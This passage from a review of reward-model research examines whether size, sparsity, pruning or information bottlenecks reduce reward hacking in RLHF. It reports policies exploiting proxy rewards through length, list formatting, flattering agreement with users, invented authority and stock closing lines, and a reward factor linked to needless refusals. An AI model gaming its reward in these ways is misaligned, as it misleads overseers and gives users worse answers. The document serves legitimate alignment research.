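Small reward models also made training less stable. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the best result before collapse came at step 350. Wang and colleagues moved it to step 950 by limiting extreme rewards and changing how they averaged the training loss. Training with the 72-billion-parameter model was stable without these measures, although that test used a different policy. They attribute the difference to noisier rewards from small models. They did not use a gold reward, but the growth in length and the gap between the two Arena-Hard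 scores are fairly direct signs of exploitation.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result for images and video in *RewardDance*. They increased their reward models from 1 to 26 billion parameters and reported better outputs and less reward hacking, though they inferred the drop in reward hacking from how much the rewards varied late in training.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found a smaller benefit from size, with one exception. They trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters in nearly the same way and used each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy. The reward models learned from human preferences for general chat and from right-or-wrong labels for mathematics and programming. Before training with the reward models, the policy averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. The table shows its average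 after training with each of two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. GRPO scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

| Algorithm | Answers sampled per prompt | 9-billion reward model | 32-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model always did better, but its lead halved when the policy sampled more answers per prompt. The lead came mostly from reasoning tasks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the policy did slightly worse after PPO with the larger reward model than it had before.

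The exception was AlignBench, a Chinese-language benchmark for following human preferences, where the smaller reward model had a clear advantage. Hou and colleagues had removed the benchmark's reasoning questions. They suggest that the larger reward model overfitted noise in the preference labels, but they did not test this.

The suggestion is plausible because preferences for open-ended chat are probably noisier than labels for correct mathematics. It would also fit the theory that large reward models learn mistakes that small ones cannot. But in Coste and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models kept their advantage despite noisy labels. A small reward model might also do better only because the benchmark overvalues the same surface features that the reward model does. Wang and colleagues' uncorrected Arena-Hard scores had this problem. Testing Hou and colleagues' explanation would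 require training both sizes again on cleaner labels and checking whether the smaller one lost its advantage.

These benchmark scores do not directly measure exploitation. A policy can improve at mathematics while it learns to flatter users, and it can stop improving without exploiting anything. In Hou and colleagues' runs, the reward kept rising long after most benchmark scores had levelled off. The policy could have been exploiting errors or learning real improvements that the benchmarks do not cover.

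### Does the reward model need to be larger than the policy?

A large policy can write more kinds of output than a small one, so it might find a reward model's errors sooner. If so, the important number would be the reward model's size relative to the policy's, and developers would have to enlarge both together.

Gao and colleagues found that policy size had almost no effect on the peak, since their two policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues found a large effect with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Their 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130, their 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320, and their two smaller policies near the end of the recorded steps.

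Both results could be right, because the 8-billion-parameter policy may have moved further at each step and so reached the same KL divergence sooner. A plot of gold rating against KL divergence would settle this. But the study's surviving KL records went through smoothing and other processing that the researchers could not fully reconstruct, and they advise against using the records for precise comparisons.

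The early peak also depended on the kind of judge. With an answer-only judge of 4 billion parameters, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450 and had the highest average rating in the study, 1,645. So a policy twice the size of its judge doesn't always overoptimise early.

There is also no sign that a reward model stops being useful once it is larger than the policy. The 4-billion-parameter policy kept improving as its answer-only judge grew from 4 to 14 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues got their best results for a 7-billion-parameter policy from a reward model ten times its size. If the policy and reward model are limited to 12 billion parameters in total, the best split may depend on the training method. In the creative-writing study, an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge beat a 4-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter judge by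 132 points when the judges were answer-only, but lost by 86 points when they were reasoning judges.

Larger policies gain less from the same reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, Hou and colleagues measured average gains on reasoning tasks of 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter policy. This may have little to do with exploitation, because the larger policy starts from a higher level, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so there is less for the reward model to correct.

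What a reward model can check may matter more than either size. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. At both sizes, outputs for about 90% of newly collected prompts scored higher than reference answers that were supposed to be hard to beat. The researchers read the outputs and found that many were worse than the references and had exploited the reward model.

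In the same study, when test scores peaked depended on the type of task. On tasks with an automatic check, such as running a program, scores improved throughout training. On tasks where the reward model compared outputs with a known correct answer, scores rose until about step 2,800. Without a known answer, they began to fall after about step 2,100. The tasks also differed in other ways, but a correct answer gives a reward model information that extra parameters can't always replace.

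### Flawed answers that fool large reward models

Another way to study exploitable errors is to write flaws into answers by hand. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of answers in which one is sound and the other contains a deliberate flaw. The 13 kinds of flaw include an invented authority, a missing step in an argument and the removal of necessary caveats. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. In those pairs, the flawed answers are on average only 1% longer than the sound ones, so a preference for length can't explain many of the reward models' mistakes.

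The researchers tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on 967 of the pairs. The models scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. The largest model reached 79.9%, below one with 3 billion parameters (82.8%) and one with 8 billion (84.1%).

This ranking doesn't show that size is useless, because the three models come from different developers or used different training data. Two of the eight belong to the same family, InternLM2, and there the larger one did better overall:

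| Type of flaw | InternLM2, 1.8 billion | InternLM2, 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported authority | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| Broken reasoning | 66.4% | 80.7% |
| Excessive agreement or missing caveats | 63.3% | 82.9% |
| Answer to a different question | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| Style over substance | 79.3% | 88.1% |
| All pairs | 70.0% | 79.9% |

The larger model was worse only at spotting false authority. The difference is 12 pairs out of 198, so it may be partly chance. It could also be real if the larger model had learned to reward citations without being able to check them.

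These percentages measure overrating, but not whether a policy would find the flawed answers or whether they would outscore everything else it writes.

### Fixing errors without adding capacity

Liu, Bo and colleagues also reduced these errors without making the reward model any larger. Their method, HARVE, changes only the reward head, which is the list of weights $w$ that turns the final activations $h$ into a score:

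1. Choose the three or four kinds of legal or compliance flaw on which the reward model does worst.
2. For each kind, take the training pairs that the model ranks wrongly and average the change in $h$ from the sound answer to the flawed one. This gives a direction in which the model moves when a flaw fools it.
3. Find the part of $w$ that lies along these directions, written $Pw$, and subtract a multiple of it:

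$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, moving an output along those directions no longer changes its score. If $\alpha$ is larger, the model penalises the movement. For example, if an output used to gain 4 points for each unit of movement along one of the directions, it loses 1 point per unit when $\alpha$ is 1.25. The researchers chose a separate $\alpha$ for each reward model, and every value was between 1.1 and 2.5, so the edited models penalise the features that fooled them rather than just ignoring them.

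Every model's share of correct rankings rose on the kinds of flaw the edit targeted. The paper's text gives the average gain as 21.1 percentage points, but the gains in its results table average 24. On the other kinds of flaw, five models improved and three became slightly worse. Fine-tuning on the same training pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons, helped much less than the edit did.

According to the paper's category results, the edit raised the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from 67.5% to 79.7% on the whole test set, almost the same as the largest model, with 20 billion, scored unedited. The smallest model's final activations must already have contained information that separates many sound answers from flawed ones, but the reward head had weighted it badly. A lack of capacity therefore can't have caused the errors that the edit corrected.

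However, the comparison favours the edited model because the examples used to edit it had the same kinds of flaw as much of the test. The researchers also did not train a policy against any edited reward model, and a policy might learn to exploit other errors that the edit did not fix.

### Size, base model and training recipe

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that known biases persist in five reward models, four of them near the top of a standard ranking. All five scored confident wrong answers above hesitant wrong ones. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Several newer models also penalised long answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the old preference for length. These models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

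Their test of excessive agreement comes closest to separating the effect of size from other differences. They gave each reward model questions it could answer correctly by itself, but added a wrong answer suggested by the user. They measured how often the model gave its top score to an answer that agreed with the user. Each row in the table below differs from the one above it in essentially one respect.

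| Base model | Size | Training recipe | Agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | Skywork | 43% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | Skywork | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Skywork | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Allen AI | 58% |

A thirteenfold increase in size lowered the error rate by 19 percentage points. Changing the base model raised it by 7 points, and changing the training recipe raised it by 27. The table may even understate the larger Qwen3 model's advantage, since that model can answer more questions correctly and so was probably tested on harder ones. Comparing only the first row with the last would misleadingly suggest that larger reward models are more likely to agree with a mistaken user.

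Comparisons between model families can disprove the claim that a larger reward model is always harder to fool, since one counterexample is enough, but they can't show that size has no effect, because the smaller model may have had better data. Comparisons within a family come closer to measuring the effect of size, though the larger model usually also has more knowledge from pretraining.

Within a model family, how much size helps depends on the error. Fein and colleagues also measured how strongly rewards correlate with an answer's resemblance to a particular language model's writing style. The average strength of this correlation was 0.12 for the small Qwen3 reward model and 0.09 for the large one. Some biases are also easier to remove than others. Removing a single direction from the final activations reduced the biases about length and hesitant wording, but it could not reduce agreement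 with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct users or causing other harm. This suggests that the reward models represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way.

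## Do pruning and enforced sparsity make reward models more robust?

Sparse reward models often predict preferences better than dense ones when training data are noisy or scarce. There is much less evidence that they are harder to exploit. Nearly all the experiments measured accuracy, and the only one that tracked gold reward under optimisation changed several things besides sparsity. Accuracy is a poor substitute for tracking gold reward, because *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that a reward model's accuracy correlates only weakly with the performance of the resulting policy.

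The timing of sparsity also matters, because the remaining weights can adapt to it during training, whereas pruning a trained network may remove weights that the remaining ones depended on.

### Sparse weights

*Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2025) introduced R2N, a method for training simulated robots when most of what they observe is irrelevant. The researchers took standard tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run, and added random numbers to the observations so that 70 to 90% of the inputs were noise. A simulated teacher then compared pairs of short clips using the true reward.

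The reward model is a small network with four hidden layers of 128 units. R2N makes only its input layer sparse:

1. Before training, set a random 80% of the input layer's weights to zero.
2. Train on the teacher's comparisons for 100 updates.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Activate the same number of unused weights, choosing those with the largest gradients, where a small change would reduce the loss most.
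5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

In a layer with 10,000 possible connections, 2,000 exist at any time, and R2N moves 400 of them each round. The connections gradually shift towards the relevant inputs. R2N treats the input layers of the policy and its critic similarly.

Muslimani and colleagues added R2N to three existing methods on five tasks. It raised the final return (the total true reward) in all 15 combinations. The gains ranged from 8% to more than 2,000%, with the largest on a task where the dense versions had learned almost nothing.

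The sparse reward model accounts for only part of the improvement. The table shows returns on the cheetah task with 1,000 comparisons, where 90% of the inputs are noise.

| Reward model | Policy and critic | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 238 |
| Sparse | Dense | 265 |
| Dense | Sparse | 327 |
| Sparse | Sparse | 385 |

The difference between 238 and 265 is small compared with the variation between runs. A sparse reward model clearly helped only when the policy and critic were sparse too. Two other methods that made only the reward model sparse reached 240 and 219, about the same as the dense version.

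Choosing which connections to keep also made little difference on the cheetah task. With a random 80% of the weights fixed at zero, the return was 377, nearly as high as with R2N, so most of the gain there came from having fewer connections. On the hardest task, making a humanoid stand, the return was 155 when the connections could move and 81 when they were fixed. On the cheetah task without noise inputs, R2N did worse than the dense version, with a return of 710 compared with 765.

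These results provide little evidence about exploitable errors. A reward model that responds to the noise inputs gives noisier rewards, but the policy cannot raise its score through those inputs because it cannot influence them. A closer test would add irrelevant inputs that the policy controls, as a language model controls the length of its answers.

### A sparse output layer

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, made the last layer of language reward models sparse. They added an L1 penalty to the training loss:

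$$\text{loss} + \beta\sum_i |w_i|$$

Here $w_i$ are the weights that turn the final activations into a score. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, so weights that contribute little become exactly zero. Weight decay pulls more weakly as a weight shrinks, so it rarely produces exact zeros.

In theory, sparsity reduces the number of comparisons a reward model needs. Suppose the network's $d$ final features are fixed and people's preferences depend on only $k$ of them. With $n$ comparisons, the best achievable error is then proportional to

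$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}{n} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{d}{n}$$

The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model has 2,048 final features. With 800 comparisons, the L1 penalty left about 92 of the weights (4.5%) nonzero. If preferences really depended on only 92 features, the error would be about a seventh as large, ignoring constants.

When Yao and colleagues trained only the last layer of this model, the penalty raised accuracy by at least 3%. When they trained the whole network, the gain was 0.9%, both for this model and for Pythia-70M. The smaller gain makes sense, since a penalty that helps select features is less useful when training can also change them. Even the 0.9% may be slightly overstated, because it comes from the highest point of a curve fitted to results at many penalty strengths.

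Yao and colleagues left the effect on policies to future work. The penalty sets weights to zero, which removes the reward model's response to some of the unused directions described earlier. But a penalised reward model, like a small one, will probably lose weak, unusual cues more readily than common ones such as length.

### Sparse latent factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, tested a sparse reward model under optimisation. Their model, BNRM, calculates its score from 1,024 latent factors:

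$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{1024} \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\ \Phi_k \ge 0$$

$\theta_k$ measures how strongly factor $k$ is present in an output, and $\Phi_k$ is the weight of that factor for all outputs. Local sparsity means that most $\theta_k$ are zero for any one output. Global sparsity means that many weights $\Phi_k$ are close to zero, so those factors hardly ever affect the score.

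Suppose one factor measures correct reasoning and another measures length. A long, weak answer has strengths of 2 and 5 on these factors, while a short, better answer has strengths of 3 and 1. If both factors have a weight of 0.3, the long answer scores higher, 2.1 to 1.2. If training reduces the weight for length to 0.01, padding adds little to an answer's score, and the short answer scores higher, 0.91 to 0.65.

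The model is Bayesian because the network outputs a probability distribution for each factor's strength and training draws random values from it. The weights $\Phi_k$ have distributions too. The loss penalizes distributions that differ from a prior that peaks at zero. A ReLU also sets the scale of some distributions to exactly zero.

Duan and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons, starting from Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-2B, which have about 2 billion parameters each. They then ran best-of-n on 1,000 prompts with up to 405 samples per prompt, a KL divergence of about 5 nats, and scored the selected outputs with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. On Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary reward model gave its own selections the highest scores, but those selections had the lowest gold reward, while BNRM's had the highest. The researchers report that the ordinary model led to overoptimisation as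 KL divergence increased, while BNRM's scores stayed consistent with the gold reward.

This is the most direct evidence that a sparse reward model can resist optimisation. BNRM adds very few parameters, so nominal capacity can't explain the difference. But the gold model's name suggests that it was trained on the same collection of comparisons as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors.

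It is also unclear whether sparsity caused the improvement. BNRM differs from the ordinary model in several other ways, including its non-negative factors, its random sampling and a learning rate five times as high. No experiment tested these changes separately. The closest experiment varied the strength of the penalty that pulls the distributions towards the prior. Accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7% with the penalty ten times weaker and 72.5% at the standard setting, compared with 64.5% for the ordinary model. The penalty's exact strength therefore seems to explain little of the gain, though ReLU may still have made the factors sparse.

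Duan and colleagues also tested BNRM with wrong labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench after training on 40,000 comparisons.

| Base model | Labels flipped | Ordinary reward model | BNRM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0% | 64.5% | 72.5% | 8.0 |
| Gemma-2B | 25% | 61.1% | 67.6% | 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 75.7% | 79.7% | 4.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25% | 67.5% | 80.6% | 13.1 |

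If BNRM helped mainly by not memorising wrong labels, its advantage should grow when more labels are wrong. The advantage more than tripled for Gemma-2-2B but shrank for Gemma-2B. With 400,000 comparisons and a quarter of the labels flipped, it was only about 3 points for both models.

### Which errors remain?

BNRM relies much less on length than an ordinary reward model does. Duan and colleagues tested both on pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between reward and length was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for BNRM. But the ordinary model chose the better answer in about a third of these pairs, and BNRM's accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points higher. BNRM therefore still preferred the worse answer most of the time, perhaps because that answer was better formatted.

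Its factors give some idea of what it rewards. GPT-5 described the outputs that activated some of the 20 factors with the largest weights. One factor responds to badly handled safety questions, including harmful instructions and needless refusals. Its strongest example was a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Another responds to very short answers, and a third to step-by-step formatting, whether or not the content is correct. Because no weight can be negative, these factors can only raise the score. A policy could exploit the formatting factor by turning every answer into a list of steps.

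The results after reinforcement learning are mixed. Duan and colleagues used a larger version of BNRM to train two 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points on eight benchmarks, but the individual scores in the paper average out to gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. Nearly all of the larger gain comes from two benchmarks. One is the trivia test TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. Training on general instructions probably didn't teach the policy that many facts, so accuracy may have risen because the policy phrased its answers differently.

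Two human experts also compared answers from a policy trained with BNRM with answers from the same policy before training. On average, they preferred the trained policy in 51% of 50 pairs and the original in 31%. This suggests that the training improved the policy, but the experts did not compare it with a policy trained with a dense reward model.

### Reward models built on sparse autoencoders

BNRM learns its factors from human comparisons. A sparse autoencoder can learn them beforehand from ordinary text, which gives the reward model less opportunity to build factors around mistakes in the comparisons. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM in this way:

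1. Train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. A layer with 4,096 units gets 65,536 latent factors, and only the 192 strongest are active for any one input.
2. Discard all the layers above the middle one.
3. Give each factor a weight, and use the weighted sum of the active factors as the score.
4. Train these weights and the remaining layers on 80,000 comparisons, while the autoencoder stays fixed.

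The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. An ordinary Llama reward model with 7.5 billion parameters scored 71.8. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's learned factors with random ones, the score fell to 68.4, so learning the factors from text helped. They did not test the same half of the network without sparse factors, so the effect of sparsity itself is unknown.

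Model size still affected the scores. The versions built from a 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.5 and 64.2, about ten points below the version built from an 8-billion-parameter model.

SARM's factors are easier to inspect than ordinary units, but they can still reward superficial cues. One factor with a positive weight supposedly represents ethical considerations, but it also responds to a stock closing line that invites the user to ask further questions. A policy could add that line to any answer. Zhang and colleagues did not optimise a policy against SARM in their main experiments, so it is unclear whether a policy would learn to do this.

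Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, also start from a sparse autoencoder but leave the language model unchanged. They find the 128 factors active more often in preferred answers and the 128 active more often in rejected ones. They then measure how far the model's activations extend in each factor's direction, and train a small network to turn these measurements into a score. The measurements are rarely zero, so SparseRM is closer to a narrow layer than to a network with sparse activations. With 1,000 labelled examples, SparseRM was more accurate than most of the reward models they compared it with.

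They also used SparseRM to train a policy over five rounds. In each round, the policy generated pairs of answers, SparseRM removed the pairs it scored as being in the wrong order, and the policy trained on the rest with DPO. The results matched or beat those with other reward models. But the researchers reported only the best round for each method, which would hide any decline caused by overoptimisation.

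Sparse autoencoders can also help correct a reward model after training. *SteerRM* (2026) compares answers that differ only in format, finds the factors that respond to the difference, and suppresses them whenever the reward model scores an answer. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse factors to detect when a reward model is relying on unstable features. It leaves monitoring those features during policy training to future work.

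These methods remove a response that someone has identified as harmful, as HARVE (Liu and colleagues) does by editing the reward head. Ordinary pruning instead removes small weights regardless of what they do. No published experiment seems to have pruned a trained language reward model, or rounded its weights to fewer bits, and then optimised a policy against it. SARM comes closest because it drops half the layers, but it retrains the rest with three passes through the comparisons.

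### Does pruning make a network less sensitive?

Work on other networks gives some reason to expect pruning to help. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues studied policies whose observations an attacker can change slightly. They proved a limit on how much reward the attack can cost:

$$\text{reward lost} \le C\,\varepsilon\prod_{\ell}\lVert W_\ell\rVert$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker can make, $C$ depends on the task and the type of policy, and $\lVert W_\ell\rVert$ measures the size of the weights in layer $\ell$, for example as the square root of the sum of their squares. Setting a weight to zero can't increase this measure, so pruning can't raise the limit.

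The network itself can still become more sensitive. Suppose two hidden units both copy the input $x$, and the output is 5 times one minus 4 times the other. The output is then $x$, so changing the input by 1 changes the output by 1. If pruning removes the weight of −4 because it is smaller in magnitude, the output becomes $5x$ and is five times as sensitive, even though the product in the formula falls from 9.1 to 7.1. In a reward model, the weight of −4 might be a penalty that offsets another unit's excessive reward for length.

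The proof assumes a feed-forward network whose other weights stay fixed during pruning. It doesn't directly cover transformers, whose attention layers have a different form. Training after pruning can raise the limit again.

Pedley and colleagues also pruned policies during PPO training on three simulated walking tasks. At moderate sparsity, certified robustness improved by up to 25% while performance without attacks stayed at 95% or more of its original level. Their theory also includes a penalty that grows with the total change in the weights, which explains why pruning can help up to a point and then do harm.

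They cite similar results for image classifiers. Cosentino and colleagues found that some networks with up to about 96% of their weights removed classified attacked images more accurately than the original networks. These were "lottery tickets", sparse subnetworks that researchers identify by pruning and then retrain, so the result supports training with sparsity more than pruning a finished network without retraining it.

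Reward models differ from policies and classifiers in that how they rank outputs matters, not how much their scores change. If a developer halves every score, the reward model becomes half as sensitive, but best-of-n still selects the same outputs. In reinforcement learning, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty. Lower sensitivity helps only if it reduces the scores of overrated outputs more than it reduces the score differences between good and bad outputs.

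### Why rare cases matter

Sparsity can make a reward model lose features that matter in only a few comparisons. With an L1 penalty, this happens because a weight stays at zero unless moving it away from zero would reduce the loss faster than it increases the penalty.

Suppose a feature detects invented citations, which appear in a share $p$ of the comparisons and always in the worse answer. The feature has a strength of 1 when it is present, and the rest of the reward model can't tell which answer in those pairs is better. Giving the feature a negative weight then reduces the loss at an initial rate of $p/2$, so the weight stays at zero unless $p$ is greater than $2\beta$. In their experiments on the last layer alone, Yao and colleagues set $\beta$ to $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which gives

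$$p > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 3,200 comparisons, the feature must appear in more than 1.8% of them. If the rest of the model scores the answers with invented citations much higher, the threshold drops to about 0.9%, because correcting the mistake reduces the loss faster. A stronger activation also lowers the threshold, and more data lowers it for every feature.

If invented citations appear in 0.5% of the comparisons, the reward model will learn no penalty for them in either case. The missing penalty lowers its accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and gains from sparsity on other comparisons could easily hide that loss. But suppose the model also rewards citations in general, so that answers with invented ones get the highest scores. If the policy writes such an answer once in 400 outputs, best-of-1,000 sampling will return one 92% of the time.

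Pruning after training carries a similar risk. A feature that appears in few comparisons receives few updates, so its weights may stay small and be among the first pruned. As with the rarely active unit described earlier, whether removing them does harm depends on whether the feature lowered or raised the scores of outputs the policy later produces.

Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, argues that reward hacking is mainly a failure on rare cases. According to this argument, groups of units that specialise in rare inputs get little training, so their effects on the score are unreliable, and optimisation moves the policy towards inputs where this is so. Liu gives a bound in which part of the error on rare inputs grows with

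$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of specialised groups}}{\text{number of rare training examples}}}$$

By this formula, removing three quarters of the groups reduces that part of the error as much as collecting four times as many rare examples. But removing groups may increase the error on common inputs, which the bound also includes. The bound doesn't show whether a particular group detects bad outputs or overrates them.

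Liu recommends strengthening these groups instead of pruning them. The proposed method is to find units that are more active on rare inputs, test how strongly small changes in their activations affect the score, and create extra training examples for the most vulnerable groups. Liu has not yet tested this method in experiments.

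## Does a narrower internal representation reduce exploitation?

Another way to limit a reward model is to restrict how much its last layers can retain about an output. In dialogue experiments, this restriction mostly reduced exploitation, but one team found that it made the policy far worse in mathematics. A representation can also narrow by accident during training, and the reward model may then look robust only because a policy learns so little from it.

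### How an information bottleneck works

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, start from the fact that many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons. If people prefer detailed answers, a reward model can learn to value detail or length, and the data may not show which is right. InfoRM therefore uses an information bottleneck, which keeps what predicts a person's choice and penalises everything else:

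$$\max\; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\mid Y)$$

Here $X$ is the text, $Y$ is the person's choice and $S$ is the reward model's internal description of the text. $I(S;Y)$ measures how much information the description contains about the choice. The other term measures the additional information it contains about the text, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this additional information is penalized.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real text, so InfoRM optimises a bound on them:

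1. A language model reads the prompt and the output, and a final layer produces 128 means $\mu$ and 128 standard deviations $\sigma$.
2. The model adds random noise to get the description, $s = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$.
3. A small network turns the 128 numbers in $s$ into a score.
4. Training minimises the usual ranking loss plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of each description's distribution from a standard bell curve.

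For one dimension of one output, that divergence is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log\sigma^2\right)$$

A dimension with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 adds no penalty, but it contains only noise. Separating good outputs from bad ones with means of 2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds a penalty of 3.8 nats per output. If $\beta$ is 0.1, this adds 0.76 to the loss for each pair. Guessing at random gives a ranking loss of 0.69, so this much precision always results in a higher total loss than guessing with no penalty.

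The bottleneck removes a cue that adds nothing useful to the features the model already represents. In the earlier example of length and accuracy, a reward model that can detect accuracy doesn't need to encode length too, so the penalty removes length, whereas a model that can't detect accuracy keeps length. The method should therefore work best in a reward model with enough capacity to detect the real feature.

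Rare features are more likely to be kept than under the L1 penalty on weights. A feature that shifts the mean only in outputs that contain it adds no penalty on other outputs, so its rarity alone doesn't make the penalty outweigh the benefit of keeping it.

### InfoRM under optimisation

Miao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label 20,000 pairs of outputs, and trained proxy reward models with 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO. With an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy reward kept rising, especially when 25% of the labels were wrong. With InfoRM, both rewards kept rising, with or without label noise.

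Adding the bottleneck raised the final gold reward more than enlarging the reward model did. But InfoRM also improved with size, so the best combination was a large network with a restricted final representation.

In further experiments with 7-billion-parameter models and human comparisons, GPT-4 judged the resulting policies against each other. The table shows how often it preferred the policy trained with InfoRM and how often it preferred the other. The remaining judgments were ties.

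| Opponent's reward model | Helpfulness: InfoRM wins / loses | Summaries: InfoRM wins / loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.5% / 12.0% | 70.4% / 11.6% |
| Ordinary, with a KL penalty | 49.0% / 19.5% | 68.6% / 9.8% |
| Ensemble | 43.1% / 23.8% | 61.4% / 10.5% |
| Average of several models' weights | 41.1% / 25.5% | 63.1% / 18.3% |

InfoRM's lead was not universal. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it practically tied with the weight-averaged model, at 30.3% to 29.2%.

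InfoRM and the ordinary reward model had nearly the same held-out accuracy on helpfulness comparisons (73.7% and 73.6%), so this measure would not have predicted the improvement. The gap was wider on unfamiliar data. For example, InfoRM scored 46.9% against 40.6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote much shorter answers, which suggests that the bottleneck removed some of the reward for length.

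Miao and colleagues tested internal representations with 32, 64 and 128 dimensions and varied $\beta$, the strength of the penalty on information, from 0.001 to 0.1. The policy did best with 128 dimensions and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the highest values tested. So within these ranges, the benefit came from a stronger penalty rather than from fewer dimensions.

### Why overoptimised outputs stand out

InfoRM's internal representation can also reveal exploitation. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag overoptimised outputs, meaning ones that were too cautious, ignored the request or repeated themselves. Across 16 datasets, the flagged outputs mostly lay far from the initial policy's outputs in InfoRM's representation. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's activations were often normal outputs.

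The penalty probably explains the difference. It pulls every description towards the same bell curve, so ordinary outputs fill a compact region and unusual ones fall outside it. Without the penalty, a reward model's activations for ordinary outputs can be widely scattered.

To detect exploitation during training, Miao and colleagues grouped the policy's outputs into clusters and measured how far each cluster was from the nearest output of the initial policy. When a policy was trained against an ordinary reward model on helpfulness prompts, the resulting index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. They suggest stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average change so far.

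The follow-up, by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extends the finding to four language models and 15 datasets. It replaces the clusters with the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2 = (s-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-m)$$

Here $m$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the descriptions of the initial policy's outputs. This distance accounts for how much each direction normally varies, so a shift of 1 is extreme where the standard deviation is 0.1 and unremarkable where it is 2.

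If the descriptions follow a bell curve in 128 dimensions, $D^2$ averages 128 and exceeds 168 for only 1% of the initial policy's outputs. The method classifies outputs beyond such a threshold as hacked, so a share well above 1% is a warning sign. Miao, Ding and colleagues also subtract a penalty for this distance from the reward during training, which lets the policy change its wording freely as long as the descriptions stay in the normal region.

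If InfoRM's internal representation leaves out formatting, this kind of detector will miss a policy that exploits another reward model through formatting, because that policy will not appear as an outlier.

### Where the bottleneck failed

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared InfoRM with their own method, CausalRM, in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, and InfoRM did badly in mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with PPO against each reward model. In the table, "familiar tests" are the two benchmarks the training data came from, and "other tests" are five others.

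| Reward model | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Policy's correct answers, familiar tests | Policy's correct answers, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

Training against InfoRM left the policy much worse than it was before training. InfoRM's score kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, so the policy was exploiting InfoRM. This evidence is unusually strong because answers were checked against known correct ones instead of being scored by a gold model, which could share the proxy's errors.

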